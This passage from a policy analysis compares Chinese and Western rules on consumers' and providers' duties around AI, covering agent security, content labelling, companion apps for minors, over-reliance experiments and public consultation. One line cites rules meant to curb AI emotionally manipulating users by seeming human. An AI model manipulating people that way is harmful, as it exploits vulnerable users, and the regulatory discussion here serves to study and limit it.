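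Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, recommends that organisations isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, limit its exposure to the internet, check add-ons for malicious code, withhold administrator rights and keep logs of the agent's actions. Organisations can hire someone to do this. A consumer could install the official version and refuse administrator rights, but would probably need help with the rest. A provider could take most of these steps for everyone through the default settings.

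### Labels on AI-generated content

China's labelling rules put most of the work on companies. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to add a visible or audible label, such as a caption on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording, to AI-generated content that could mislead the public. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, stating that AI made the content and which provider's service produced it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers if they find one. If they find no hidden label but detect other traces of AI, they must mark the content as suspected AI output.

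Users have binding duties here too. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide a label. A provider can supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep records for at least six months. These rules are close to what Liu and Ma propose. Declaring a video takes a few seconds, but the requirement does little to stop fraudsters, who will not declare anything and can often get rid of the metadata by taking a screenshot.

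### Minors and companion apps

Chinese regulators ask the least of users in their rules on human-like companions. The Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued these interim measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, they cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The December 2025 draft covered emotional interaction of any length, but the final wording probably excludes a customer service bot that comforts an angry caller once.

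The strictest provisions concern children. *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, sets out two of them:

- Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships.
- They need the consent of a parent or guardian before offering other human-like services to children under 14.

The company behind Banban, the invented companion app, could therefore not offer a 15-year-old a virtual girlfriend, but it would not need to ask the parents before offering a character who talks about homework. Providers also may not generate content that could encourage minors to behave unsafely, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026).

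Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists content requirements, safety assessments and anti-addiction measures for users of all ages, with extra protection for minors and the elderly. Under the December draft, providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and a human would take over the conversation if a user clearly threatened suicide or self-harm.

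The Huanqiu commentary expresses doubt that existing protections for minors work, citing media investigations which found that special modes for minors were often a formality, with no compulsory identity check, so teenagers could easily get around them. CSAC's *Guidelines for providing generative artificial intelligence services to minors* (2025), an industry standard, took effect in December 2025. Its drafters include Alibaba, Baidu and the company behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, so some of the biggest providers at least know what it recommends.

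Some vulnerable adults may also fall outside the special protections. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the measures identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and want regulators to also consider mental condition. A bereaved 40-year-old may be in more danger from a virtual partner than a cheerful 70-year-old. But a provider would then have to collect or infer facts about people's mental health to know whom to protect. Measures that apply to everyone, such as limits on late-night messages, avoid this problem.

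The law firm Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration has also consulted on measures for digital virtual humans, so more rules may follow. The paper describes the 2026 rules as a layered system to address the risk that AI will emotionally manipulate people by seeming human.

### What Western consumers owe

The EU's AI Act protects consumers but requires almost nothing of them. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its AI literacy duty covers employees and others who operate a system on a company's behalf, so a bank has to think about training its clerks but not its customers. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that these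 people had sufficient AI literacy, but since the 2026 amendments they only have to support it.

European law still expects some care from consumers, though indirectly. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products, including AI software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for certain harms from a defective product, but a court can reduce the amount if their own fault contributed to the harm. So a consumer who ignored a clear warning may receive less money, but has not broken any rule.

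The United States may ask more of people who use AI companions than China does, although Chinese proposals usually ask users to take more care and Western ones usually protect them more. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, compares China's draft measures on AI companions with laws in New York and California. Xin finds that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and leave adults to decide how close to get to it and to bear the consequences, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and requires companies to build values into the design.

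Xin somewhat understates the American duties. California requires AI companion providers to have a procedure for suicidal users, to give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break, and to take steps to avoid showing them sexually explicit images. Companies also face lawsuits after users' deaths. *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are We Still Rational People?", 2026), a Fudan report led by Xin, discusses the cases against Character.AI and OpenAI. However, the Chinese rule removes the virtual partner altogether, while California's reminder leaves the decision to the teenager.

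Advice to consumers hardly differs between countries. In July 2026 two Singaporean agencies told individuals to protect their personal information, verify AI-generated content before relying on it, and keep healthy boundaries with AI, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* (2026), from Australia's Gradient Institute, covers responsible use, over-reliance and what to believe. These guides are evidence that an emphasis on careful use is not distinctively Chinese.

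### Whether labels, warnings and training work

Experiments suggest that labels affect people, though not always in the way regulators want. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments in 2024 in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain judged news headlines. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. China's labels also show where content came from rather than whether it is true, so they should help someone who receives a message in a relative's cloned voice more than someone trying to judge a news story.

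Warnings seem to work better when they come with a particular answer. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Users cannot add such phrases themselves, and the phrases help only if the provider can make the system express doubt at the right moments.

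Changing the way people use an AI system can reduce over-reliance more than explaining its answers does. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested an AI that suggested how to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who were given the suggestion with an explanation. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. That is a good argument for regulation, because a company competing for users has little reason to add a helpful step that annoys them.

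The evidence on literacy training is mixed. In 2022, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin gave people short tutorials on machine learning before a decision task. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task, but people who were bad at it relied on the model as much as before. If that holds more widely, training will help least with people who are bad at the task, who need it most.

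All five experiments were short and took place outside China, so they are weak evidence about Chinese consumers who use the same app for months. None of them measured emotional dependence. In a four-week trial of 981 people, published by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues in 2025, those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial did not test whether a reminder to stop would help.

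Surveys suggest that many users do not check AI answers. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which covered 47 countries including China, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. Training users in China would mean reaching hundreds of millions of people, as the China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI there in June 2025.

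### Whether the public helps make the rules

People have more reason to accept duties they helped to write, but the best evidence on what the Chinese public wants stops at the end of 2020. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) covers 395 articles on WeChat, where nearly half the writers were researchers, and 372 posts on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, 65% of which came from the general public.

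| Share of recommendations | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and standards | 31.2% | 15.1% |
| Several groups share responsibility | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Technical measures | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Companies regulate themselves | 9.9% | 5.7% |
| Personal responsibility | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Ordinary users therefore seemed much keener on personal responsibility than the experts were, though only 14.2% of the Zhihu posts, about 53, recommended anything. The Zhihu percentages fit a total of 53 recommendations, of which just 15 would be for personal responsibility. Mao and Shi-Kupfer also use the term to mean individuals, or humanity as a whole, learning and adapting to a future with AI, rather than using AI carefully. One post advised people to learn some programming and quoted Sun Tzu on knowing your enemy. Its writer probably wanted to keep up with AI more than to accept blame for misusing it.

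Online debate can influence policy. In 2018 internet users criticised the company Megvii for a video of a system that would monitor pupils' faces and emotions in class. The education ministry later said it intended to regulate AI applications in schools. Mao and Shi-Kupfer also write that censors remove posts and paid commentators steer discussions, which limits this influence. They found no non-governmental organisation on WeChat that specialised in AI governance, so nobody represented users full-time.

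China formally consults the public, but often briefly. LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) carries a notice dated 17 April with a deadline of 26 April, nine days later. The draft guide for users was open for two weeks, and the binding companion measures for about four, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. A technology company with a legal department can respond in nine days, but a parents' group would struggle to find the draft, meet and write a reply in that time.

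The drafters changed the companion measures after the consultation, for instance by limiting them to continuing interaction. That change also eases the burden on companies, so it does not show that users had any influence. Publishing the comments, with the names of organisations and the reasons for accepting or rejecting each proposal, would show whose objections influenced the measures.

### When a duty should move

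Giving each duty to whoever can affect the risk does not settle who should bear it when several parties can. A useful rule from law and economics is to put the duty on whoever can prevent the harm with the least effort or expense. If all 515 million Chinese users spent 20 minutes reading one service agreement, it would take them about 170 million hours. A provider could protect most of them by not training on their conversations unless they agreed. For a malicious fake video, by contrast, the easiest precaution is for the user not to make it, so the rule puts that duty on the user.

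In less obvious cases, incident records could show whether users or providers can more easily prevent harm. Investigators would review several hundred harmful incidents involving consumers and ask whether the user had a clear warning, could have followed it without special knowledge, and ignored it. If most accidents involving AI agents fit that description, regulators could fairly ask more of users. If most victims had only left the default settings unchanged, the duty should move to the provider.

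A randomised trial could compare the remedies. Researchers would divide Chinese chatbot users into four groups, which would get a general warning, an hour of literacy training, a design that makes users give their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, or no change. A month later, each person would get one planted wrong answer to a harmless question. With about 360 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share who accept the wrong answer. If training worked as well as the design change and its effect lasted, there would be a good case for public education. If only the design change worked, telling users to be careful would mostly shift the blame for errors onto them.

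The companion measures also create a natural experiment, because children now need a guardian's consent to use human-like services only if they are under 14. If late-night use fell much more among 13-year-olds than among 14-year-olds after July 2026, the consent rule would probably be the reason, and regulators could consider raising the age. If it fell equally or not at all, either parents approve requests without much thought or children lie about their age. Providers would then need to verify ages or make the product safer for everyone.
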